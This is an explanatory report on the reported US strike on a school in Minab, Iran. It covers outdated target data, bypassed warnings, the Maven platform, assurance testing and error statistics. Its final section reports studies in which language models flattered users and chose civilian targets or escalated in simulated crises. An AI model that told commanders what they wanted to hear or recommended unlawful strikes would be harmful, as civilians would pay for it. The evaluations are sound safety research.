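As the war approached, Pentagon leaders pressed their subordinates to supply targets quickly, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Analysts first updated the "high-tier" targets, which were mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft that most directly threatened American forces. Many lower-tier entries, including the school, stayed unchanged. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency".

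The databases' warning reached the right people, but it showed only that information was old, which was true of many targets. The analyst described the actual change in a note, but the note was in a tool that the planners did not use, so neither warning alerted them to the change in time.

Updating the records of launchers and aircraft first made sense, because those weapons could kill American troops within hours. Buildings don't move, so commanders could have struck the launchers on the first day and held off on each lower-tier building until an analyst had checked its record against a recent picture. A few dozen reviewers could have checked 1,000 buildings in a day. The delay would have given Iran time to move people and equipment out of some buildings. That would have been a real military disadvantage, though probably a smaller one for targets the planners had ranked low.

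Officers at US Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Just Security writes that they reportedly did not check the data against current images or intelligence. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school before midday, as parents were hurrying there. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact. An American official quoted in Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) called the strike a "targeting error" in which the military mistook the school for part of the base next to it.

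### Why the casualty counts differ

In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that at least 165 civilians were killed. Other outlets reported at least 175, a figure that The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) attributes to Iranian state media. In July, CNN cited another state media count of 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the toll at 156, including 120 children.

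The first counts were made while rescuers were still recovering bodies, and identification continued for months. In July Iranian officials announced that DNA tests had matched 62 body fragments to 32 pupils. Early counts could easily have counted the same person twice. Missiles also hit other buildings nearby, so some totals may include people who died outside the school. The figure of 156 is probably the most reliable, because it comes with a breakdown: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic worker and an unborn child.

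### An investigation without a published result

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Within about two weeks, unnamed officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

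The United States normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. For Minab, they were complete within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered this stage for Minab as of early July, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

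The DIA had supplied the data, and a US official made the reasonable defence to CNN that the case needed an investigator with no ties to Central Command or to any agency involved in the strike. A general from outside the command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. But CNN's sources said that Central Command then let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while its forces were still bombing Iran. An independent inquiry can't prevent further mistakes unless the people choosing targets learn what it found.

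The official said the findings had been delayed since April because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which required further examination. They were still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Until they are published, accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the rush for targets rely on anonymous sources. Many news outlets tell the same story, but several only repeat CNN or the Los Angeles Times, and the original reporters may have spoken to the same few officials, so the articles are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be.

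### Human error, AI or both

Two weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. The base was a deliberate target, probably from a list Central Command had built over decades. The analysts had missed subtle changes in the pictures, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti writes that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. According to Reuters, a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

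This account is convincing about where the error began. The building had become a school by 2016, before Project Maven existed, so AI can't have created the original label. The claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is weaker, because the Pentagon already had software that could compare old and new satellite pictures. That software may not have helped because, in the common practice Albergotti describes, human reviewers looked at a target a day or two before the strike and asked for an automated comparison only if they noticed something odd. It would therefore have been of little use for finding changes the reviewers overlooked.

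Bloomberg's report of 18 September, also based on officials' accounts, blames a wider chain of preventable failures, including gaps in the information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Officials also said that Trump's demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to compile targets.

The two accounts are compatible if the analysts made the mistake and the software helped it go uncorrected. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean that planners assumed Maven had already reconciled its sources, so that a building without an alert needed no further check. It could also mean that leaders set a pace that the software could sustain but the reviewers could not. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, described this second danger to O'Connor, saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time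 to review each target. CNN's account fits the second meaning better, because its sources say that the warnings existed and commanders chose to bypass them.

Maven's role is largely unknown. The Decoder cites reports that the platform, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no public evidence shows whether the school was one of them. If it was, Maven may only have retrieved and ranked an entry that people had filed years earlier. It is also unclear whether Maven proposed the weapon, whether Claude summarised any documents about the site, or whether Maven's users could see the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were in the Pentagon's "target-development platform", which could mean the databases, Maven or both.

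The evidence for the staff cuts is better, though their effect on this strike is uncertain. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm by the end of fiscal year 2025. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. In July, officials told The Intercept (2026) that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

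A former official also told TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, that the no-strike list was already known to be out of date and that work on updating it stopped after the cuts. A Central Command spokesman denied reports that only one person was assigned to the command's civilian-protection work. The entry had been wrong for more than eight years before January 2025, so the cuts did not cause the error, but they may explain why nobody found it in the final year.

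### Why several checks can fail together

American forces put a target through several checks, but most of these depend on information that someone else has already filed, so all of them could miss even a school with painted walls.

| Check | What the checkers examine | What sources report about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review of the entry | The entry and the imagery on file | Reviewers looked several times, but nobody updated the database |
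| Vetting by intelligence agencies | The intelligence behind the entry | Central Command may not have requested this optional step |
| Legal review | The target folder | Lawyers would have removed the building had the folder identified it as a school |
| No-strike list | Protected places already on the list | A former official says that the list was out of date |
| Final look, a day or two before | The folder, and new pictures if someone asks for them | It is unclear whether anyone compared old and new pictures |

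If an outdated record lists a building as part of a naval base, a lawyer who relies on that record has no reason to object to a strike. Software that compares the target with the no-strike list won't catch the error either if the building is a school that nobody has added to the list.

Suppose a target list contains 1,000 wrong entries and three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same entry in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1 per cent, so on average one wrong entry gets through. More get through if the reviewers tend to miss the same entries.

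Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors cannot be seen in the record that all three reviewers read. Each reviewer still misses 100 errors: the 50 hidden ones and 50 of the other 950. All three miss every hidden error, but they almost never all miss the same visible one. About 50 wrong entries therefore get through instead of one, although no reviewer has become less careful. If all 100 errors that each reviewer misses were hidden, all 100 would get through.

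Adding a fourth reviewer of the same record would barely reduce the 50 errors that get through. But suppose the fourth reviewer checks each entry against a new picture and misses a fifth of all errors, including a fifth of the hidden ones. The 50 would fall to about 10, even though this reviewer is only half as reliable as the others by the measure applied to them. A headquarters with a few spare hours should therefore use them to get new evidence before adding another reviewer of the same record.

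Fusion software can hide this problem because the 179 data sources behind Central Command's Maven are not all independent. A map symbol, a target folder and a language model's summary may all repeat one DIA entry, and an officer who sees them side by side may mistake them for three separate confirmations. A display that showed each item's original source and date would help officers see that all three came from the same entry.

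Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came "from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis said that AI that merely copies the military's existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. On this view, the greater danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### The changes to Maven

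Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source intelligence (publicly available information, such as websites and commercial maps) and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

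These changes address the right weakness because they bring in evidence from outside the target database. An automated comparison with public maps, websites and recent pictures would probably have flagged the school. It would be less reliable for a village clinic with no website and no sign on the roof, so a building's absence from public sources should never count as evidence that it is military. An enemy could also plant false information online.

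How much the flags help also depends on how many are false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings. If the software flags 18 of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, staff receive 67 flags, of which about one in four is correct. At half an hour each, three reviewers could examine them all in a 12-hour shift. If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent, staff receive 214 flags, of which only about one in 12 is correct. They would then need nine reviewers, who would soon expect each flag to be false. In both cases the software misses two civilian buildings, and officers may take the missing flags as a sign that those buildings are safe to strike. The public accounts of the new features give no error rates.

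Commanders could bypass even a better flag, as CNN's sources say they did with warnings in February. A stronger rule would suspend a strike on a flagged building until a named person had resolved the contradiction, with an exception for urgent threats to troops. The reported changes strengthen review before authorisation, but the public descriptions do not mention an automatic hold. A hold would be compatible with Pentagon officials' statement that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own, because a person would still decide whether the target stays on the list.

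Maven's main limit is that it cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. An analyst may use Maven to find that a barracks is now a school, while MIDB still lists it as a barracks. Another command, an ally or a different program that draws on MIDB will receive the old label. The same kind of gap kept the 2019 note from being passed on, except that the better information is now in the planning platform.

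Letting Maven rewrite the database automatically would be risky, because a false "civilian" label could protect a missile depot and a false "military" label would spread to every user at once. A person with authority over the entry should decide whether to change it. Analysts who find a contradiction need a reliable way to reach that person, and the entry should be visibly marked until the decision is made. In his letter, Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report concerns about a target and for others to review it afterwards. The new features will produce many more such concerns, so the DIA will need enough staff to resolve them.

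## What assurance means and what testing can show

After Minab, Central Command and its suppliers added new flags for suspect targets to Maven, but there are no public figures on how often those flags are right. An officer deciding whether to rely on them needs *assurance*, meaning a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use under stated conditions.

Such a case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim might be that the flag catches nine in ten buildings in southern Iran that have changed from military to civilian use. The evidence might be a trial on 400 buildings whose histories analysts have checked. The argument explains why the results for those 400 buildings should apply to thousands of others, for instance because the testers drew the 400 at random from the same provinces. People easily leave out the argument because a high score looks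 convincing without it.

Assurance is broader than accuracy, certification or security accreditation, though it is often confused with them. Accuracy is the share of right answers in a particular test, so it is one piece of evidence. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets a standard, but that standard may have been written for another use. Security accreditation allows software onto a protected network because attackers should find it hard to break in or steal data, but a detector can pass every security check and still mislabel half the lorries in a picture. American law covers the security of military AI in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, and the assessment of models separately in Section 1533 of the same act.

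*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, organises all the evidence about a system, from the origin of its training data to its cybersecurity tests, around explicit claims. Its process has three phases: prepare for assurance, establish it, and maintain it while the system is in service. Assurance must be maintained because test results describe the software and the theatre only as they were on the day of testing.

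### A sample case

Suppose a headquarters wants to approve the claim "this tool may nominate buildings for human review in this theatre". Under this wording, the tool may nominate buildings but not people, an officer must examine each nomination, and evidence from another war is not enough. The claim depends on at least five smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
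| The tool finds most military buildings | A test on buildings known to be military | Analysts mostly know about the obvious ones |
| It rarely flags civilian buildings | A test on a random sample of all buildings in the theatre | Someone must establish what each building is really for |
| Reviewers reject most wrong flags | A trial with the actual staff at wartime pace | People work more carefully when they know it is a trial |
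| Each flag rests on recent data | The dates and origins of the records and images | A recent edit may hide an old observation |
| Staff will notice if performance drops | Regular checks of a random sample | Staff may drop these checks when they are busiest |

The second claim is probably the hardest to support. An expert can label a picture of a tank by looking at it, but testers would normally take a building's label from intelligence files. In a test based on the files for Minab, a tool that called the school military would have been marked correct. A tool scores higher on such a test when it reproduces the errors in the files. Testers therefore need a source that was not used to build the tool, such as recent reports from people on the ground, but collecting these for hundreds of buildings is slow.

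The first claim has a similar difficulty, because the test set can include only sites that someone has already found. It will include a barracks with a fence and a parade ground, but it may lack a rocket store in an ordinary warehouse. If such sites are missing, the measured detection rate will be too high, and the test can't show by how much.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that it is almost impossible to assemble data that captures every aspect of a battlefield. They are right, but an assurance case does not need complete data if its claims are limited to the conditions the data covers. A headquarters that has tested its tool only on farmland in summer can approve it for those conditions and require another test before using it over a coastal city. They also object that developers have sidelined the layered checks that engineers apply to other systems whose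 failure can kill. That criticism is harder to answer, since those checks exist and a buyer could insist on them.

Human review can make the case for trusting a tool circular. The supplier can excuse the tool's wrong nominations because an officer will review each one, while the headquarters can justify quick reviews because the tool passed its tests. Each then relies on a check that the other has not made. Only a trial of the tool and the staff together can show how many wrong nominations get past both.

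Someone must also judge whether the finished case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes discussions with stakeholders about using such cases to certify autonomous machinery. Ideally, any two auditors would reach the same verdict on a case, but objective criteria are hard to find, and guidelines for building a case differ. Auditors need to know both safety engineering and data science. Suppliers may also want to hide the inner workings of their components to protect trade secrets. For Maven, those suppliers would be Palantir and every company whose models run on the platform.

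### Why most flags can be wrong

Military buildings are rare, so even a good detection tool can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a theatre has 100,000 buildings, of which 500 are military. The tool's *sensitivity*, the share of military buildings it flags, is 90 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of civilian buildings it leaves unflagged, is 99 per cent. The tool flags 450 military buildings and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,500 civilian buildings, which is 995. Only 31 per cent of its 1,445 flags are correct.

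The tool's overall accuracy is still 99 per cent. A program that labelled every building civilian would score 99.5 per cent without finding any targets. A single accuracy figure is therefore close to useless when targets are rare.

The mix of cases in a test can mislead just as badly. If the testers use 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian buildings, the same tool correctly flags 900 of the military buildings and wrongly flags 10 of the civilian ones, so 99 per cent of its flags are right. In the theatre, the figure is 31 per cent because a much smaller share of the buildings is military.

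| Military buildings per 100,000 | Specificity | Right flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 500 | 99% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |

The last row could describe the same theatre late in a campaign, after the force has destroyed most of the military buildings. The tool works as before, but 24 of every 25 flags are now wrong. A headquarters that keeps asking the software for new targets will get a worse list each time, and staff who remember the good early results may be slow to notice.

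Human review removes many false flags but not all. If officers followed wrong advice in 8.3 per cent of cases, as the West Point cadets did, they would approve about 83 of the 995 civilian buildings. Even if they also approved all 450 correct flags, about 16 per cent of the approved list would be civilian buildings. At half an hour per flag, the review would take more than 700 hours.

### How many trials an error rate needs

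Suppose the headquarters wants evidence that the tool wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian buildings. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no errors in *n* trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without an error therefore support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed is three divided by the error rate, which gives 300 trials for a rate of 1 in 100 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. To support the 1-in-1,000 claim, testers need about 4,750 trials if one error occurs and about 6,300 if two occur. A tool that only just meets that claim would still wrongly flag about 100 civilian buildings in the theatre described above.

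The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from one drone flight over a village may show the same 40 buildings repeatedly, which is closer to 40 trials than to 3,000. A result averaged over all conditions can also hide a failure in one of them. If the headquarters wants the same guarantee for clear weather, snow and darkness separately, it needs 3,000 trials in each.

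Sensitivity is even harder to measure precisely, because there are few known military buildings to test on. If a tool finds 90 out of 100, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 82 and 95 per cent. In a theatre with 500 military buildings, the tool would miss about 90 at the low end of that range and about 25 at the high end.

A tool's confidence score can't replace these trials. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence, according to Air Force Times. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The score would have been useful only if someone had first compared it with results from similar conditions.

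### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in March 2026. Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a similar drop in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

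Maven's first models were worse. Their detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), summarising Manson's book, reports that the first generation scored below 30 per cent in new terrain, and at times below 10.

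The 60 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what Maven can do now, because developers have had years to retrain and replace the models. No newer comparison with analysts seems to be public. More recently, in Ukraine, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. But that is one manufacturer's estimate for software on drones, and Maven also draws on satellites, radar and other sources.

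The 2024 figures also omit the number of false alarms Maven produced, so a headquarters can't use them to work out how many of Maven's flags were right. They measure only whether the software recognised an object, not whether the object was a lawful target.

They also do not show that analysts would do better without Maven. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point notes that algorithms can work at a larger scale than people, but not necessarily more accurately. Suppose a set of images contains 100 rocket launchers, and the analysts have time to look at a tenth of the images. If they spot 84 per cent of the launchers in those images, they will find about eight. A model that searches every image and spots 60 per cent will find 60, along with an unknown number of false alarms. A fair test would compare analysts using Maven with analysts working without it for the same number of hours.

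Counts of output are even weaker evidence of quality. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven's help, passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest day. The number that the corps identified correctly is not public.

### Evidence from operations

Results from real wars avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but they rarely isolate the effect of the software. The largest public comparison concerns Somalia, where Maven's models arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, examined alleged US strikes there in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, which readers can also use to calculate deaths per strike.

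| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the shares correspond to about 9 such strikes before and 31 after, a gap at least this large would arise more than one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

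Policy changed at about the same time. President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. His administration relaxed the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

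Maven may also have played little part at first. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They began to benefit from it only later, with a contractor's help. Some of the strikes in the "after" column may therefore have involved no AI.

The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there since 2007, whereas the US military accepts five deaths. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The headline's claim that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm" is accurate about the timing, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI caused the increase, which the data cannot show. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures do not support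 that claim either.

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and two friends were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

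If Barakat's account is true, a standard accuracy test would count this detection as a success, because there was a vehicle on the road. The commander needed to know who was in it and whether they were a threat, and a vehicle detector doesn't determine either. A detector that finds more vehicles gives commanders more of these decisions to make, often within seconds.

Airwars and The Independent examined a third case, the American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that computer vision had helped find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when it was hit.

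When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the second answer is accurate, Central Command cannot compare the results of strikes with and without AI, even in secret. It would not know how often the tool's nominations are wrong in war, which is the most valuable evidence for an assurance case.

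This gap would be fairly easy to close. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. If staff copied that notice into the strike record, investigators could sort cases by tool and version. The Pentagon could also run current models on stored footage of past strikes whose outcomes it knows. A member of the Maven team has claimed that AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Running models on the drone footage would directly test such claims, provided the models had never trained on it.

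### Who checks the tools

In the United States, the services and defence agencies do most of the work, under guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Officer. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this arrangement. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that puts speed first, and in February it counted 378 uses of AI. The chief AI office has a Responsible AI Division to speed up adoption through rigorous testing and monitoring while also removing policy barriers. These aims can conflict when a test takes longer than a commander wants to wait.

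The oversight office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That is one person for every 126 uses of AI. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. The projects included target recognition, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Ten projects are too few to describe all 378 uses of AI, and a project may have had good tests under another name. But the three respondents who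 did not know about monitoring can't claim to be maintaining assurance.

Congress has ordered a more uniform system. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up an assessment team by June 2026. The Pentagon must also finish a standard framework by June 2027 and assess every major AI system by January 2028. The framework must set performance standards, test procedures, documentation rules and validation periods, and the team must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use. These requirements are sensible, but the deadline for assessing Maven falls 22 months after the war in Iran began.

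Two features of the law may weaken it. First, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven easily qualifies, but a specialised tool that 60 targeting officers use every night would not, however many strikes it influenced. Second, the Chief Digital and AI Officer leads the assessment team. CSIS reports that a March 2026 memo gave the same office oversight of the Maven Smart System, so the official responsible for Maven's success will also lead the team that sets the standard for judging it. The Pentagon's operational test office could provide a more independent view, but the department proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

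Britain's rules are more detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), centres on an approved operating domain, which is the environment in which developers have demonstrated acceptable performance. Developers must test across this whole domain, including realistic edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside it. They must keep training, test and verification data separate, and a different team uses the verification data to check the model independently. Once the system is in service, users must monitor its performance and whether conditions still fall within the approved domain.

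The directive requires testing across the domain ("must"). It only recommends ("should") evidence that the testing was sufficient, such as how much of the domain it covered, and an expert's check on outputs that support risky decisions. For a targeting tool, these two recommendations are arguably as important as the testing itself.

It is also unclear how closely practice follows the directive. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says that each major defence organisation now has a senior officer responsible for AI ethics, but these appointments do not show that any particular tool has passed its tests. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, says that the second part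 of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not available to the general public. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the challenges of putting the directive into practice.

Less is known about NATO's version of the Maven Smart System. The alliance acquired it in the spring of 2025, according to Kraus, and no test results for it appear to be public. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that responsible AI processes increase assurance between allies. That could happen if members exchanged full assurance cases, including data and failures, since a British officer can't judge a Maven target list from an American statement that the software passed. Even a full American case would be only a starting point, because NATO's version may use different data, and staff at its headquarters work under different procedures.

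### When the model changes

In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the company. All of the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, from xAI, "way faster". Michael did not cite any test results, though the Pentagon may have some that it keeps secret. Users' preferences are weak evidence, because people can easily tell when an answer is quick and well written but may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

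A new language model does not invalidate everything in an assurance case.

| Evidence in the existing case | After the language model changes |
|---|---|
| Tests of the computer-vision models | Still valid if those models and their sensors are the same |
| Security accreditation of the network | Mostly still valid, but the new model needs its own check |
| Tests of summaries, rankings and suggested plans | No longer valid |
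| Trials with reviewers | Doubtful, because reviewers learned to spot the old model's mistakes |
| Results from past operations | Valid only for the old model |

A better average score is not enough to restore the assurance case. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong. If they share 10 of these errors, the new model gets 20 questions wrong that the old one answered correctly. Reviewers who know that the old model confused place names will keep looking for that error, and may miss that the new model drops the word "former" from "former barracks". JSP 936 addresses this risk by requiring tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update.

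Testing also becomes harder to keep up when models change often. Michael wants the Pentagon to use several models because the leading one may change every month. This protects the department from depending on one supplier, but each model and each new version needs its own evidence. Testers can reuse questions only if suppliers never see them, since a company that knows the questions can tune its model to pass. If users can choose between three models, a reviewer also needs to know which one produced a given summary.

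The same reasoning applies when unchanged software is given a new job, as Assaad and Dorsey point out about Maven's move from video analysis to targeting. Tests of how well it sorted video provided little evidence of how well it would rank targets.

A headquarters can reduce the work by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks. In the example above, they would disagree on 60 of the 1,000 questions. At half an hour each, officers could check these in 30 hours and find all 20 of the new mistakes, though they would miss the 10 that both models make. This method only works while the old model is available, which is a problem when the headquarters is changing models because it was ordered to remove the old one.

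## How language models behave as planning advisers

Two models are fairly easy to compare on yes-or-no questions, because each answer can be marked right or wrong. But language models in a headquarters also write assessments and draft courses of action, which have no answer key. If an officer asks what to do about a warehouse, the model could propose an air strike tonight, a week of drone surveillance or an attack on the road its lorries use. Experienced officers could reasonably disagree about which is best.

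Mistakes in written advice are also harder to see than image-recognition errors, such as a box drawn around the wrong vehicle. A language model may drop the uncertainty from "analysts suspect that the warehouse holds rockets" and write "the warehouse holds rockets" in a paragraph that is clear and uses the correct abbreviations.

The advice also depends on how the officer words the question. "How should we destroy the warehouse?" assumes a strike, while "What should we do about the warehouse?" leaves other options open. A related weakness is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. If a major mentions that the general favours an air attack, the model may offer only variations on an air attack. Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

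### Unlawful targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models choose illegal targets. In each run, one model played six imaginary governments through 14 turns of an air crisis. Every turn, each government picked three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomatic messages and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times.

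| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | About 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A run contains 252 choices, so even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Random choices from the menu would have produced 42 such strikes per run. The models usually avoided civilian targets, but not reliably. The dual-use figures are harder to judge, because a bridge that carries an army's supplies may be a lawful target.

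Drinkall also measured the models' tolerance of civilian harm by giving each dual-use or civilian target a fixed number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models therefore moved towards more dangerous kinds of target as the crisis went on, but the figures do not predict how many people would die. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took the same test.

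In *WARBENCH* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from wars since 1945, with names removed and legal problems added, such as human shields and protected cultural sites. They counted how often each model recommended something lawful when a legal constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, did so 92 per cent of the time, and a small Llama model 31 per cent. Small models matter because a unit with poor communications may want one that runs on its own equipment. Compressing models to fit such equipment made their decisions much worse, while asking them to reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

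The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rate at which Claude would give unlawful advice in routine use may differ from 8 per cent. Li and colleagues also found that how often a model refused to answer did not predict how lawful its answers were. A buyer who sees a model decline a few shocking requests therefore learns little about whether the plans it writes are lawful.

### Simulated nuclear crises

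The earliest research used much older models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) partly repeats a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five models tested in the 2024 experiment showed some initial escalation, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear ones were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A 2025 follow-up found much the same with 12 newer models.

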